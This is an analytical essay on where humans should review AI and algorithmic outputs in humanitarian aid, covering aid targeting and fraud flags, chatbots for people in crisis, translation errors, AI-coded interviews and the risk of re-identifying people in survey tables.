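A later study in Afghanistan, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), found phone data nearly as accurate as measures of assets or spending for identifying the very poorest families. It compared each method with the choices of an existing anti-poverty programme, and the result holds only for households that owned phones. Together, the two studies provide reasonable support for using phone data in an emergency when better records don't exist, as long as people without phones can qualify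 another way.

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan and the World Bank to drop this kind of ranking and move towards universal social protection. That would remove the cutoff, but it requires a larger budget. The Togo researchers also simulated dividing a fixed US$4 million equally among 154,238 registrants, which comes to about $26 each. By their measure, which gives more weight to money that reaches poorer people, every targeting method could do better than equal division if it paid a suitable number of people. A government that can raise taxes can choose between targeting and universal protection, but an aid agency halfway through a cash programme usually can't.

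### Flags and matches that stop aid

Some outputs take away aid that a family already receives. A *fraud flag* marks a record as suspicious, for instance because a government file links the family to a car. *Biometric matching* compares fingerprints, faces or irises to confirm that someone is the registered cardholder or to search a database for people who have registered twice.

An identity check can reject the right person, for example when manual work has worn down their fingerprints. A search for duplicate registrations can wrongly match two different people, and the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of people registered. Checking 100,000 people for duplicates involves comparing about five billion pairs. If the software wrongly matched one pair in 100 million, it would flag about 50 pairs of different people as duplicates. If the programme automatically blocked both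 records in each pair, about 100 people could lose their aid.

The Indian state of Telangana has used a platform called Samagra Vedika, which combines government databases into a profile of each resident, to check who qualifies for subsidised food and other benefits. *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in Telangana* (Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi, 2024) reported that thousands of poor people were denied food because of faulty profiles, and that the government knew about the errors but did not fix them. According to the version of the investigation on the website of the Pulitzer Center, which supported the work, the system wrongly tagged the family of a woman named Maher Bee as owning a car.

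Another woman, Bismillah Bee, had been waiting more than seven years for her rations, even though officials were involved in her case. They believed the algorithm over her, and when they finally accepted that it was wrong, they gave a different reason for refusing. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* describes her case and puts the number of people wrongly denied food at over 15,000.

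Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, told the reporters that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He called Samagra Vedika transparent and accountable. A rule that treats every applicant alike can reduce corruption, but the claim of transparency is harder to accept. Amnesty International (2024) tried to audit the software but couldn't finish because it had trouble getting access.

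In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) had already considered a much larger set of cancellations, after a complaint that Telangana had cancelled 1.9 million ration cards without giving the holders a hearing. The court ordered the state to check all the cancelled cards in the field. According to Chowdhury's *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (2022), the judges told the state that it could not cancel cards first and verify them later.

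It is unclear how many of these cancellations were wrong, or how many came from Samagra Vedika, so dividing 15,000 people by 1.9 million cards wouldn't give an error rate. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown* traces deletions to a search for duplicates after the state added Aadhaar numbers, India's national identity numbers, to its food database. The petitioner's lawyer blamed a computer algorithm and errors in entering Aadhaar details, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious*. The state has nevertheless kept Samagra Vedika and used it to vet applications for new ration cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*.

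An agency that checks software's flags before cancelling aid must decide whether to keep paying the flagged families in the meantime. Suppose that software flags 1,000 families who each receive $50 a month, that 900 of the flags are correct, and that checking takes a month. If the agency keeps paying, $45,000 goes to families who don't qualify. If it stops paying, 100 families who do qualify lose a month's food money. The case for paying is stronger when flags are often wrong and checks are quick. But an agency that suspends payments has little reason to hurry the checks, because the families bear the cost of delay.

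### A queue, but no rejections

Nowak (2026) turns this concern into a general rule in *AllotNet*. A system may build a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". The rule treats these actions differently because their consequences differ. Nowak argues that technology can change work quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but must do so slowly where someone could lose their aid.

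AllotNet is a model for deciding whom to help first. It is meant to learn from Allot, an online study in six languages that presents people with 27 dilemmas about sharing out too little aid. Each option in a dilemma gets a rating on seven ethical criteria. The model multiplies the ratings by weights and adds them up to give the option a utility, *u*. It then estimates how likely a person is to choose option *a*:

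P(*a*) = exp(*u*ₐ) ÷ the sum of exp(*u*) over all the options

If two options have utilities of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73 per cent. AllotNet has eight sets of weights that represent different moral outlooks, and it mixes them based on data about the participant. For an actual aid programme, a separate part of the software converts a household's intake form into the same seven criteria. Another part predicts how the household would respond to different kinds of aid, and a planner picks from up to 81 packages per household until the money runs out.

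Nowak trained the model only on synthetic data. He specified the moral preferences of an invented population, generated 104 million answers from it, and tested whether the model could recover those preferences without seeing them. It passed all sixteen checks. But the invented people weighed the criteria in the same additive way as the model and fell into eight groups, matching its eight sets of weights, which favoured the model. The test shows that the software can find the kind of pattern it was designed to find, but provides no evidence about what real people consider fair or whether the model would help real families. Nowak excluded the study's only real answers, 206 from 12 people trying out the website.

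The paper's most useful finding is a problem in Nowak's own planner. In a simulation of 400,000 households, 616 of the 1,000 with the highest moral scores received no aid package. The planner prioritizes improvement per dollar, and large families cost more to help, but the model gives no extra weight to helping more people. A household ranked 281st, with almost no income to cover its basic needs, got nothing, while one ranked 221,544th, only about 6 per cent short of covering them, got $5.90 a month because its gap was cheap to close.

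A reviewer would need to know this before trusting the order of the queue. Nowak acknowledges as much, and suggests that a programme that finds the pattern unacceptable would need to add an explicit fairness constraint. Reviewers can inspect his moral weights, but they can't similarly read the network that predicts how households respond to aid. He is also withholding the names of the seven criteria until 2030 so that future participants don't learn how the study scores them. That may be sensible for research, but a family refused aid could hardly accept it as an explanation.

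### Five thousand unread files

The simulation also raises a problem for the rule. Of the 272,508 households that couldn't cover their basic needs, about 163,000 received no package. AllotNet didn't reject them, but they still get nothing if staff review only the packages it proposes.

In a hypothetical programme, a model ranks 10,000 households for aid, and there is money for 4,000. Staff have time to read only the 5,000 highest-ranked files, and they approve 4,000 and refuse 1,000. The other 5,000 households get nothing, and nobody reads their files. Managers could truthfully say that the software only sorted the files and rejected no one, but its ranking would still be the reason half of the applicants were refused.

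Suppose that 4,000 households qualify, but only 3,200 of them are in the top 5,000 of the ranking, which is all that reviewers read. Even perfect reviewers can find only those 3,200, so at least 20 per cent of qualifying households miss out. If the programme has a fixed standard of need, reviewers would notice that they had places left over and could read further down the list. If qualifying means being among the poorest 4,000, they would fill every place from the top 5,000 and not notice that they had missed anyone.

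The rule works for rankings only if a refusal that nobody has read counts as an automatic rejection. It is easier to apply to fraud flags, because the agency can keep paying a flagged family until someone has checked the flag. With a ranking, the agency can't pay all 10,000 households while it reads their files.

Sometimes the agency can read every file. At 15 minutes a file, the unread half would take another 1,250 hours. If a reviewer costs $10 an hour, that is $12,500, enough to give 83 households $150 each. Giving up aid for 83 households to find up to 800 missed families seems worthwhile, provided the files contain enough information for a reviewer to recognise them. Home visits or reading files for a whole country would cost far more.

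Checking a random sample of households below the cutoff takes less work than reviewing them all. If staff examine 200 of the 5,000 unreviewed households and find that 32 qualify, they can estimate that about 800 of the 5,000 do, with a plausible range of 550 to 1,050. If they find none, around 75 could still qualify. These checks need fresh evidence, such as a visit or a phone call, because rereading an outdated file is likely to repeat the model's mistake. They also identify only the 32 qualifying families in the sample, so the organisation should decide beforehand what result would lead it to review the rest, and keep some places free for the families it finds.

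The programme could also approve the top 3,000 families automatically and have staff read the files ranked 3,001 to 8,000. Of the files not automatically approved, only 2,000 would then go unread. Some families who don't qualify would be approved, and where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the automatic approvals might still need a legal basis. But an unread approval usually does less harm than an unread refusal. Staff should read some files whatever their rank, including those with no score, those of families whose circumstances have just changed and, with a planner like AllotNet's, those of large households.

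### Human selection also errs

None of this helps much if people choose worse than the model does. Nowak cites a review of 42 anti-poverty schemes in 25 countries, in which every scheme missed at least 44 per cent of the people it was meant to reach. He also cites a meta-analysis that found people favour their own group by about a third of a standard deviation. That result comes from experiments rather than aid offices, so we can't infer from it how often an aid worker would favour a neighbour, but aid workers probably share the bias.

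Togo's Novissi programme provides a more direct comparison. Officials wrote its original rule for informal workers in the capital, and in the countryside it would have missed 78 per cent of the poorest, more than a lottery would have. The phone model missed far fewer. Replacing the model with the old rule to keep humans in control would have left out more poor people.

This objection shows that a human choice isn't automatically fairer, but not that a machine should be able to refuse people without a person reviewing their case. The model can put the most likely cases first while people look for families it has missed, and random checks can measure whether the reviewers' work helps. How well reviewers catch errors is a separate empirical question. If they catch very few, the money for review would be better spent on better data or more places.

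### Choosing a country of refuge

Some decisions about protection don't involve a cutoff. *EMPATHIA*, a research system by Barhdadi, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), uses language models to recommend one of five countries for each refugee. The researchers tested it on the profiles of 6,359 working-age refugees from the Kakuma camp in Kenya. Three AI agents score each country out of ten for cultural fit, emotional support and ethical protection, and the system combines the scores with weights of 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

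These weights can determine where a refugee ends up. Suppose Canada gets 9, 6 and 6 for one refugee, and Germany gets 6, 8 and 7. Canada scores higher overall, 7.2 to 6.9. If emotional support counted for 40 per cent and culture for 30, Germany would score higher, 7.1 to 6.9. The researchers say they gave culture the most weight because language, religion and contact with people from home matter so much in daily life. That is plausible, but a refugee who needs trauma care might weight the criteria differently.

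The paper's main result, 87.4 per cent, is how often the system's final assessments agreed with its own first proposals. On 500 cases, its assessments also agreed with those of human annotators 87 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the agent. Agreement with humans is better evidence, but it concerns judgements about profiles, and the study didn't follow any refugees to see how they fared after moving.

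A rule against automatic rejection wouldn't prevent a bad recommendation here, because the system recommends a country for everyone it assesses. A caseworker who sees only "Canada, 7.2" may not realise that Germany scored nearly as high. She should see the scores for all five countries and discuss them with the refugee before approving a recommendation, especially because the formula has no separate term for where the refugee wants to live.

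## Which messages and advice must be checked before they reach people in crisis?

A decision about a family's aid may take weeks, which leaves time for someone to review the file, but a person who messages a chatbot from a bus station expects an answer within minutes and may act on it straight away. A chatbot can safely answer some simple questions without review, such as when a registration office opens, if it takes the answer from a current record. A qualified person should approve what it tells people about legal status, medical treatment, mental health, safe routes, abuse or eligibility for aid, because a correction the next day may come too late. Reviewers can approve some of these answers in advance, so users don't always have to wait.

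### Where to put the person

Signpost, an information service for people in crises, describes three kinds of chatbot in its FAQ on generative AI. Some offer a fixed menu, some suggest replies to staff, and some write answers and send them on their own. Each kind allows human review at a different point.

If staff approve each draft, a moderator reads, corrects and sends every reply the bot writes. At three minutes a message, 600 questions a day take 30 hours of work, which requires about four full-time staff, and a question that arrives at night waits until morning. Any mistake the moderator doesn't recognise still gets through. She may know that a clinic has closed but not that the asylum office changed its deadline last week. She may also confirm that every sentence in the draft is true without noticing what it leaves out.

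With approved answers, experts check a set of texts in advance and the bot may only choose among them. Checking 200 answers at half an hour each takes 100 hours, after which users get replies immediately. Someone must recheck the texts whenever a rule or an address changes. The bot can also send a correct text to the wrong person, such as instructions for first-time applicants to a man who wants to renew his residence permit. People whose question isn't among the 200 get nothing useful unless they can reach a member of staff.

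Approving the source documents and letting the bot write its own answers from them is a weaker safeguard. The Norwegian Refugee Council's team chose the documents for its chatbot and decided how to handle different versions of the same policy. According to Elrha's *AI-powered knowledge Chatbot (Norwegian Refugee Council)*, the tool still needs expert review because it can merge two documents on different subjects into one answer that is not quite accurate. The bot therefore links to its sources in every reply. Those links help someone with a laptop and time to read a policy, but they are much less useful to someone who is low on mobile data or can't read the language of the source.

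A bot that answers freely and hands risky cases to staff needs the least labour. Suppose 60 of the 600 questions are risky and the bot flags 54 of them. Staff need nine hours to handle those cases at ten minutes each. The other six people get an answer that nobody has approved, and staff don't find out because they see only what the bot hands over. If staff read a random 50 of the remaining 546 conversations each evening, they would miss all six more than half the time, though over a week they would probably find about four such cases.

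The British government's digital service (GDS, 2026) reviews logs in this way for its public chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. Experts read conversations to find problems and improve the system, alongside automated tests. This helps later users, but a person who received a bad answer may already have acted on it.

The bot also has to learn which cases are risky. An opinion piece in The National (2026) warns that AI trained on historical data learns to treat forgotten crises as low priority because they were neglected in the past. The piece is about rationing aid, but the same could happen with handovers. If moderators rarely followed up complaints from one camp, a bot trained on their decisions would rarely pass on that camp's complaints.

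A chatbot should most clearly hand a message to a person when the user needs someone to act. InfoSheba, a chatbot in Cox's Bazar, the district of Bangladesh that hosts the Rohingya refugee camps, reportedly escalated a message about a missing food-card entry. Even a perfect answer can't restore an entry, so such a message has to reach someone who can change the record, rather than another helpdesk that can't. But this is a single reported success, and it doesn't show how many similar messages a bot might fail to escalate.

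### What Signpost's pilots found

The International Rescue Committee (IRC) and Mercy Corps, two aid organisations, run Signpost with other partners. Signpost publishes local information on websites and social media, and people can write in to get personal help from a social worker. IRC reports that research found this personal help was what made the service effective, but that it was hard to offer to many more people.

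IRC had a strong reason to try AI. The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) reported that IRC wanted to reach half of the world's more than 117 million displaced people, or nearly 60 million, within three years. Signpost had reached 18 million people in nine years, and IRC now puts the total at more than 20 million.

In the early pilots, the AI systems met quality standards roughly 75 per cent of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70 per cent. Staff had to review the responses before they could share them safely. At those rates, a moderator who used to answer ten people an hour could answer about 17, but she would have to catch about four substandard drafts in that hour.

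The results support using AI to help moderators, but they come from IRC itself. IRC doesn't report how many answers it tested, in which languages, or how many bad drafts the reviewers let through. The number of bad drafts let through matters most to users. Without it, the productivity gain is hard to judge, because moderators can also work faster by checking less carefully.

Nor does IRC define the quality standards in that account. Signpost has a quality framework for its chatbot, which may or may not be the one the pilots used, and it sets four standards for an answer:

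- It should be trauma-informed, with supportive language that suits the person's distress.
- It should be clear and individual, and address the person's most urgent concern.
- It should do no harm, which includes keeping confidences, avoiding political statements and redirecting serious cases to an expert.
- It should manage expectations by being honest about what the chatbot, and any organisation it mentions, can do.

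Accuracy isn't one of Signpost's four standards. Signpost considered making it a separate measure, but decided that the standards it chose already covered some of the alternatives. This is a strange choice for an information service. A kind, clear and modest reply can send someone to a clinic that closed last month, and it would pass unless the tester counted the error as harm. If the pilots used these standards, the 75 per cent figure isn't an accuracy rate.

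Signpost added the standard on expectations after its protection officers noticed that the chatbots were commanding users in an authoritative tone. Signpost prefers to tell people that contacting an organisation "would be a good first step". This wording is sensible for a refugee without papers, who may have good reasons not to go to the police. It is much less suitable for a warning about a mined road, where people need a plain instruction, which an expert should write in advance.

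IRC concluded from the pilots that its AI had to recognise its limits, check its outputs for safety and answer people directly only where it had proved reliable. IRC then built Signpost AI, a platform for making specialised agents, each with a defined role, safety rules and limits on its knowledge. Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* describes automatic checks of each answer against written rules, along with testing by human experts.

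IRC has piloted these agents in eight countries. Most of the uses it describes involve helping staff, but in some places the agents deal with users directly, so IRC has begun to move away from having a person approve every draft. It is still evaluating the quality of the answers and admits that its current programmes are unproven. It gives no newer figure to compare with the 75 per cent, though one would want such a figure before letting an agent answer without human approval.

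### Which topics need approved content?

Under CDAC Network's SAFE AI framework, chatbots in the highest of three risk tiers should be limited to low-risk topics, such as office hours. On more sensitive topics, the organisation should provide fixed text that a human expert has verified. For high-risk topics, such as mental-health advice, CDAC Network recommends that organisations refuse to use generated content and offer an alternative without AI.

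CDAC Network refuses because a vulnerable person may act on inappropriate advice, with serious personal consequences, and because bad advice can erode trust in the organisation and make its work with the community harder. The same reasoning would apply to a wrong dose of insulin, but an expert can approve one text on how to store insulin for everyone who needs it. The right reply to someone who is thinking of suicide depends heavily on what that person says next, so an expert can approve much less in advance.

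If a chatbot can't discuss mental health, refusing is safe only if the person can get help elsewhere. The bot should send an approved message with a phone number that someone will answer, even at two in the morning. If nobody is on duty then, the organisation needs to solve that problem before it launches the bot. It also has to decide where comfort ends and advice begins. Signpost wants its chatbot to use the language of psychological first aid, for instance by telling people that their safety and well-being matter. That isn't counselling, but a model that writes its own comforting sentences could easily drift into counselling, so it would be safer to approve those phrases too.

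CDAC Network names few topics, so organisations have to work out the others themselves. The limits below would be a reasonable way to apply its rule.

| Topic | What the bot may send without a person | What needs a person | What a wrong answer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Approved text on deadlines and where to find a lawyer | Advice on someone's own case | Make someone miss an appeal |
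| Medical advice | Approved first-aid text and clinic details | Diagnosis, doses, stopping a treatment | Delay urgent care |
| Mental health | An approved message with a staffed contact | Any advice or counselling | Worsen a crisis |
| Safe routes | An approved warning with an expiry time | Recommending a route | Send a family towards fighting |
| Abuse disclosures | Approved text on how to reach a trained worker | Everything after that, including any referral | Alert an abuser who reads the phone |
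| Eligibility | The published criteria | Telling someone that they don't qualify | Stop someone from applying |

The last row follows from the problem with aid rankings. If a chatbot wrongly tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for aid, she may never apply, and then no one reviewing the ranking will see her file.

A topic can also be riskier than it looks. CDAC Network gives office hours as an example of a low-risk subject, but a wrong opening time is serious for someone who has to pass two armed checkpoints to reach the office. The bot should give the date when staff last confirmed the hours, and stop giving the hours if fighting has made the record unreliable.

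How much checking an answer needs also depends on who reads it. In July 2026, Dawn's *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* described a new UNHCR legal assistant for lawyers and legal officers who represent refugees. These professionals are trained to notice when it cites the wrong rule. ALMA, an IRC assistant at an early stage of development, helps refugees and other newcomers to the United States understand which documents they need. Most of these users can't tell a plausible legal mistake from a correct answer, so ALMA needs approved text more than the UNHCR assistant does, even when the question is the same.

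IRC (2026) has also launched Sarah, an AI career coach for survivors of human trafficking and people at risk of it. Career advice is low-risk for most people, but traffickers often recruit with false job offers, so a careless suggestion could lead a survivor back into trafficking. A caseworker should at least check any specific employer before the bot recommends it.

### When a translation drops the "not"

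An expert's approval of an English text does not cover its translation. In Farsi, "you can" is *mitavānid* and "you cannot" is *nemitavānid*, which in writing differ by a single letter at the start. If a translation system drops that letter, "you cannot travel without a permit" becomes "you can travel without a permit". The new sentence is fluent and grammatical, so it doesn't look wrong.

CDAC Network lists dropped negations, subtle mistranslations and missed cultural context among the errors to look for. Most commercial models are trained mainly on English and a few other languages with plenty of written material. In other languages, they can perform worse in ways that the supplier's own tests don't show. A model trained on few examples of a language has less data on how a small prefix changes a sentence, and may default to the most common wording.

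NetHope, a group that supports non-profits with technology, also concludes in *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (2026) that ready-made models centred on English work poorly without adaptation. The paper draws on 11 case studies and cites Signpost's work in more than 40 languages as evidence. NetHope argues that adaptation isn't only a technical job and that communities should help design and validate the tools.

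An organisation can't learn from these warnings how often its own bot will fail in Dari or Hausa, so it has to run tests. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, from Mozilla.ai, offers a useful test design for guardrails, which are software that checks a model's answers against written rules. The researchers wrote 30 humanitarian scenarios in English, translated them into Farsi, and submitted all 60 to three language models. They also wrote the rules in both languages. Because the scenarios match, a difference between the English and Farsi results would suggest an effect of language rather than subject.

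This design measures how well answers follow a policy, not translation accuracy. For example, one rule requires answers on medical, legal or mental-health topics to advise the user to consult a professional. An answer with the wrong dose could still satisfy that rule. The design also uses only 30 scenarios per language, and a system that passed all of them could still fail on up to about one in ten.

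A direct test for lost negations would take fairly little work. Staff could write 200 warnings that use "not", have the system translate them, and ask native speakers who haven't seen the English what they should do according to each translation. If four translations reversed the meaning, the estimated error rate would be 2 per cent. At that rate, a service that sends 150 such warnings a day would tell about three people a day to do what the warning was meant to prevent.

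### Who can approve a translation?

A reviewer who doesn't speak the language can't approve the text, because she can't tell what it means. She can check that a phone number, and perhaps a date or a place name, has carried over correctly. If she signs off anyway, her approval confirms only that a translation exists. CDAC Network requires human review before publication, and mistranslated community materials are one of its examples. It doesn't specify there that the reviewer must read the language, but elsewhere it says that people who speak it will spot failures that others miss.

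Organisations sometimes have software translate the text back into English instead of asking a speaker to check it. This can expose crude mistakes, but it can't replace a speaker. If the translation dropped a "not", the software may put it back because the English sentence is more plausible with it. The reviewer then sees a correct warning while the user gets a reversed one. Translating back can also add new errors that make a good text look bad.

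Reviewers also need to know the subject, not just the language. A bilingual driver can confirm that a Farsi text matches the English, but not that the English states the asylum rules correctly. A legal officer can approve the source text, and a fluent speaker can approve the translation against it. The speaker should know the users' dialect, since an ordinary Arabic word in Beirut may mean something else in Khartoum. For messages about abuse, it also matters who the speaker is, because in a small community they may know the woman who wrote or the man she accuses.

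Incoming messages need the same care. A bot can pass an abuse disclosure to staff only if it recognises it, and people often use euphemisms. If the system translates a local expression for rape as "he bothered me", it may send the woman a general text about disputes with neighbours, and moderators who speak her language would never see her message. Speakers of the language should therefore help write the test messages for the handover system, with the phrases people actually use.

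If a model can't handle the users' language well enough, CDAC Network advises organisations to reconsider the type of system or refuse to deploy it. An organisation with no qualified speaker can't tell whether its model is good enough, so it should be just as cautious. It could still offer a small set of messages that speakers elsewhere have translated and approved, or connect people to an interpreter by phone. People would get fewer questions answered than with a chatbot, and they may have to wait for an interpreter, which can itself do harm. But a general-purpose chatbot in a language that nobody on the team can read is a worse choice for questions about a dose or a road.

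## When must reports and data about vulnerable people be checked before release?

A person should approve AI-written reports, summaries, tables and maps about vulnerable people before they leave the team that holds the original records. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, but a report or dataset can reach anyone who downloads it, including an armed group looking for the people it describes. The organisation can correct errors later, but it can't take back accurate information that shows where someone is hiding.

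Before approving an output, reviewers should check both whether it is true and whether releasing it would expose anyone. Suppose a summary states that a blind woman in her sixties, in a named village, accused a soldier of assault. An interviewer can confirm this against the transcript, but everyone in the village would know who she is. A summary that wrongly ranks school fees above hunger exposes nobody, but money could go to the wrong programme as a result.

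Checking whether a report is true and checking whether it exposes people usually require different reviewers. A reviewer can judge truth only if she has access to the original material and understands its language and subject. Judging exposure requires knowing who might be looking for the people described and what those searchers already know.

| Output | Who can check that it is true | Who can check whom it exposes |
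|---|---|---|
| Summary of protection interviews | Someone who can read the interviews in the original language | A protection officer who knows the local armed groups |
| Country report for asylum cases | A researcher with the source documents open | The same researcher, if the sources are already public |
| Household survey table | The analyst who ran the survey | A statistician working with someone from the area |
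| Displacement map | Field staff who have visited the sites | People from the displaced group, or staff they trust |

### How well do language models sort testimony?

Aid organisations often *code* interviews, which means labelling each one by topic to count how many families mention each need. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues compared language models with human experts at this task in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026). Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and several of them work for KoboToolbox, which offers AI coding on its survey platform and so has an interest in the result.

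The researchers used 150 invented interviews in English, because real interviewees had not agreed to let anyone test AI on their words. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the interviews from the researchers' outlines. In each, a refugee answers a question about needs that aid in the camp has not met, and many speakers only hint at the main problem. Two experienced coders independently chose the main need from nine labels: food, medical treatment, physical safety, income, education, water and sanitation, inclusivity (which covers discrimination), other, and unrelated. They disagreed on eight interviews, and a lead researcher settled those.

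The researchers then tested 46 configurations of 20 models. Each configuration coded every interview seven times, and its most frequent label counted as its answer. They measured agreement with the experts using Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If a model's labels differed from the experts' on 10 per cent of interviews, and random labels would have differed on 80 per cent, alpha would be 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.88. Researchers conventionally treat 0.80 as reliable, and 32 of the 46 configurations reached it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.922, close to the 0.938 between the two human coders. Of its codings, 92.6 per cent matched the experts'. Another 6.6 per cent named a need that the speaker had presented as important but secondary, and 0.9 per cent named something unrelated to the interview.

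Scores varied widely with the model and its settings. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.169. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.651 to 0.838 when the researchers switched on its reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. An agency that turns this mode off to save money will need to check more of the results.

Even configurations with good averages did poorly on some themes. The researchers examined 14 of the reliable configurations more closely, and nearly all made disproportionately many errors on physical safety (13 according to the paper's text, all 14 according to its table). Income and water and sanitation were the next most difficult themes, while only three configurations had trouble with medical treatment. Marston and colleagues suggest that people state hunger plainly but often only imply danger, partly because telling an interviewer about it can be risky. For example,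 a woman might say that she no longer fetches firewood alone without mentioning the threat from men at the edge of the camp.

Six of the 14 models were also weak at recognising discrimination, because they tended to label the service someone had been denied instead. If a clinic turns a family away because of the family's ethnicity, the label "medical treatment" could lead an agency to send more medicine to a clinic that still won't treat them. This finding is less certain than the overall scores because only 19 interviews tested it. A model that got 15 right counted as weak, and one that got 18 right counted as strong.

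### Reviewing by theme

Marston and colleagues propose varying the amount of review by theme. Staff would spot-check interviews labelled food or medical treatment and systematically review those labelled safety, discrimination, income, or water and sanitation. This is a better use of time than checking the same share of every label, but it relies on the model's labels to decide which interviews people read.

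Suppose an agency has 1,000 interviews from a camp, of which 100 are mainly about safety. The model labels 80 of these correctly and puts the other 20 under food or medical treatment. Safety worries staff most, so they read every interview with that label and find the 80. If they also spot-check one in ten of the food and medical interviews, they will probably find two of the remaining 20. The report would then undercount the interviews about safety by almost a fifth.

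Marston and colleagues recognise that labelling an interview "food" can hide a safety problem it describes, and they want coding tools to show each interview's secondary themes as well as its main one. Staff could then read every interview in which the model detected any sign of violence or discrimination, whatever its main label. They would still need to check a random sample of the other interviews, because the model may miss some signs.

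Real interviews are likely to be harder than these, since they involve dialects, poor translations and distressed speakers. But the human experts in the study had a clear codebook and plenty of time. Marston and colleagues argue that the best models may already be more consistent than busy programme staff, which is plausible, but they didn't test any such staff. They report that the models saved 94 per cent of the human coders' time. An agency could spend some of that time on the interviews where a wrong label would do the most harm.

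### An invented detail in an asylum file

An error in a report can also affect people whom its writer never interviewed. ACCORD, a department of the Austrian Red Cross, collects information about conditions in the countries people flee and publishes it in a database called ecoi.net. This country-of-origin information is used in asylum procedures. According to *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, a study by London School of Economics master's students Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, ACCORD uses a customised version of ChatGPT to draft short summaries in English and German. Staff check the drafts and have corrected plausible details that the AI had invented. The study doesn't give an error rate.

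Such a detail could reach an asylum decision if nobody caught it. For example, a 60-page report might explain that a militia has left a district's main town but still controls the roads around it, while the AI summary states that the militia has left the district. A caseworker who reads only the summary could conclude that an applicant is lying about a checkpoint she passed last month. Because the decision would cite a respected database, a judge hearing her appeal might see no reason to doubt it. The same sentence in the summary could count against every applicant from that district.

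Edwards and colleagues document no case in which an error got this far. They show that errors occur in drafts and that ACCORD's staff have caught some of them. The reviewer has to compare each summary with its source, because an invented detail may read just as well as a real one. One advocacy organisation that the students interviewed has two people fact-check every AI-assisted draft. If each check took ten minutes, checking 300 summaries a month this way would take 100 hours. That seems reasonable when one summary may influence dozens of cases.

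The reviewer must check a document's tags just as carefully when it enters the database. AI can suggest tags for the document's topic or the ethnic groups it mentions, and people use these tags to search. If a report on attacks against a minority lacks that minority's tag, the applicant's lawyer may never find it, and nobody reading the search results would notice that it was missing.

### Drafts in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

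In a war there may be no reliable document to check a draft against. Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms are a network of more than 700 local volunteer groups. For *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 89 of the volunteers and interviewed 15, nine of whom used generative AI in their work. Two of the researchers belong to the network, and they recruited people through existing contacts, so the figures don't represent all of its roughly 26,000 volunteers.

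Of those surveyed, 49 used generative AI for this work. About 71 per cent of all respondents agreed that its outputs usually needed verification, and 42 per cent thought its information was usually accurate. Some of the volunteers interviewed treated AI text as a draft until a person had explicitly approved it. One, who works on external communications, said the user, the wider team or another responsible person reviewed the text before anyone acted on it. This was not a rule across the network, and the researchers' analysis contains only four passages about keeping outputs as drafts, two about sending them to a group for review and four about how group review spreads responsibility.

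Collective approval suits these groups because one volunteer may not know enough to approve a report alone. One has a working phone and a connection, another was at the food distribution, and a third deals with the donor. If the AI writes that a kitchen fed 300 families for a week, only the volunteer who was there may know that it ran out of food on the third day. A programme manager in West Darfur, who didn't use AI, feared that ChatGPT would add things that hadn't happened. Donors who stopped believing the reports might stop paying for the kitchens.

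Donors can also overestimate how much of a document AI wrote. One team wrote its own project proposal and used AI only to organise it and make tables, but the donor thought AI had written all of it. Ali and colleagues recommend linking AI-assisted reports to evidence of the work without disclosing sensitive details. This restriction matters because the most convincing evidence, such as a list of everyone who received food, may also be the most dangerous to share.

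Pasting that list into a commercial AI tool is itself a release, because it sends the data to an outside company. A volunteer who runs women's programmes told the researchers she would never upload such a list, even to convert a handwritten page into a document. Another volunteer asks AI only for a general overview of a project and adds the names and budgets by hand. This keeps the names from the AI company, but they still end up in the finished report, so someone needs to check that report for exposure as well as the AI draft. Three other volunteers described similar limits but seemed to upload names, numbers or original records anyway. It isn't clear whether they removed identifying details first.

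### How a table without names identifies someone

The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2019) warns that even after names are deleted, combinations of details such as location and ethnicity can still identify people. It recommends *statistical disclosure control*, a set of techniques for measuring and reducing this risk. The invented survey below shows how such combinations can identify someone.

| Person | Village | Age | Disability | Who attacked them? |
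|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30–39 | None | Nobody |
| 2 | A | 30–39 | None | A neighbour |
| 3 | A | 30–39 | None | Nobody |
| 4 | A | 60–69 | Blind | A soldier |
| 5 | B | 30–39 | None | A soldier |
| 6 | B | 30–39 | None | A soldier |
| 7 | B | 60–69 | None | Nobody |
| 8 | B | 60–69 | None | Nobody |

Village, age and disability are the *key variables*, details that someone could already know about a person and use to find their row. Only one person in the table is from village A, in her sixties and blind, so a neighbour who knows her can find her row and learn that she accused a soldier.

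If *k* people share the same combination of key variables, the simplest measure of each person's risk is:

risk = 1/*k*

The blind woman has a risk of 1/1, or 100 per cent. The three people in their thirties in village A each have a risk of one in three, and everyone else has a risk of one in two. The *global risk* is the average across everyone in the table. The risks of people who share a combination always add up to 1, so this average is the number of different combinations divided by the number of people. Here it is four divided by eight, or 50 per cent.

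The formula assumes that the searcher knows the person is in the table. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) distinguishes someone who is unique in a survey from someone who is unique in the whole population. If nine other blind women in their sixties live in village A but weren't interviewed, the risk is closer to one in ten. However, people in a small village often know which houses the interviewers visited, which raises the risk again.

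A larger *k* doesn't always protect people either. Persons 5 and 6 have the same village, age group and disability status, so a searcher can't tell which row belongs to whom. But both of them accused a soldier, so the searcher still learns that about each of them.

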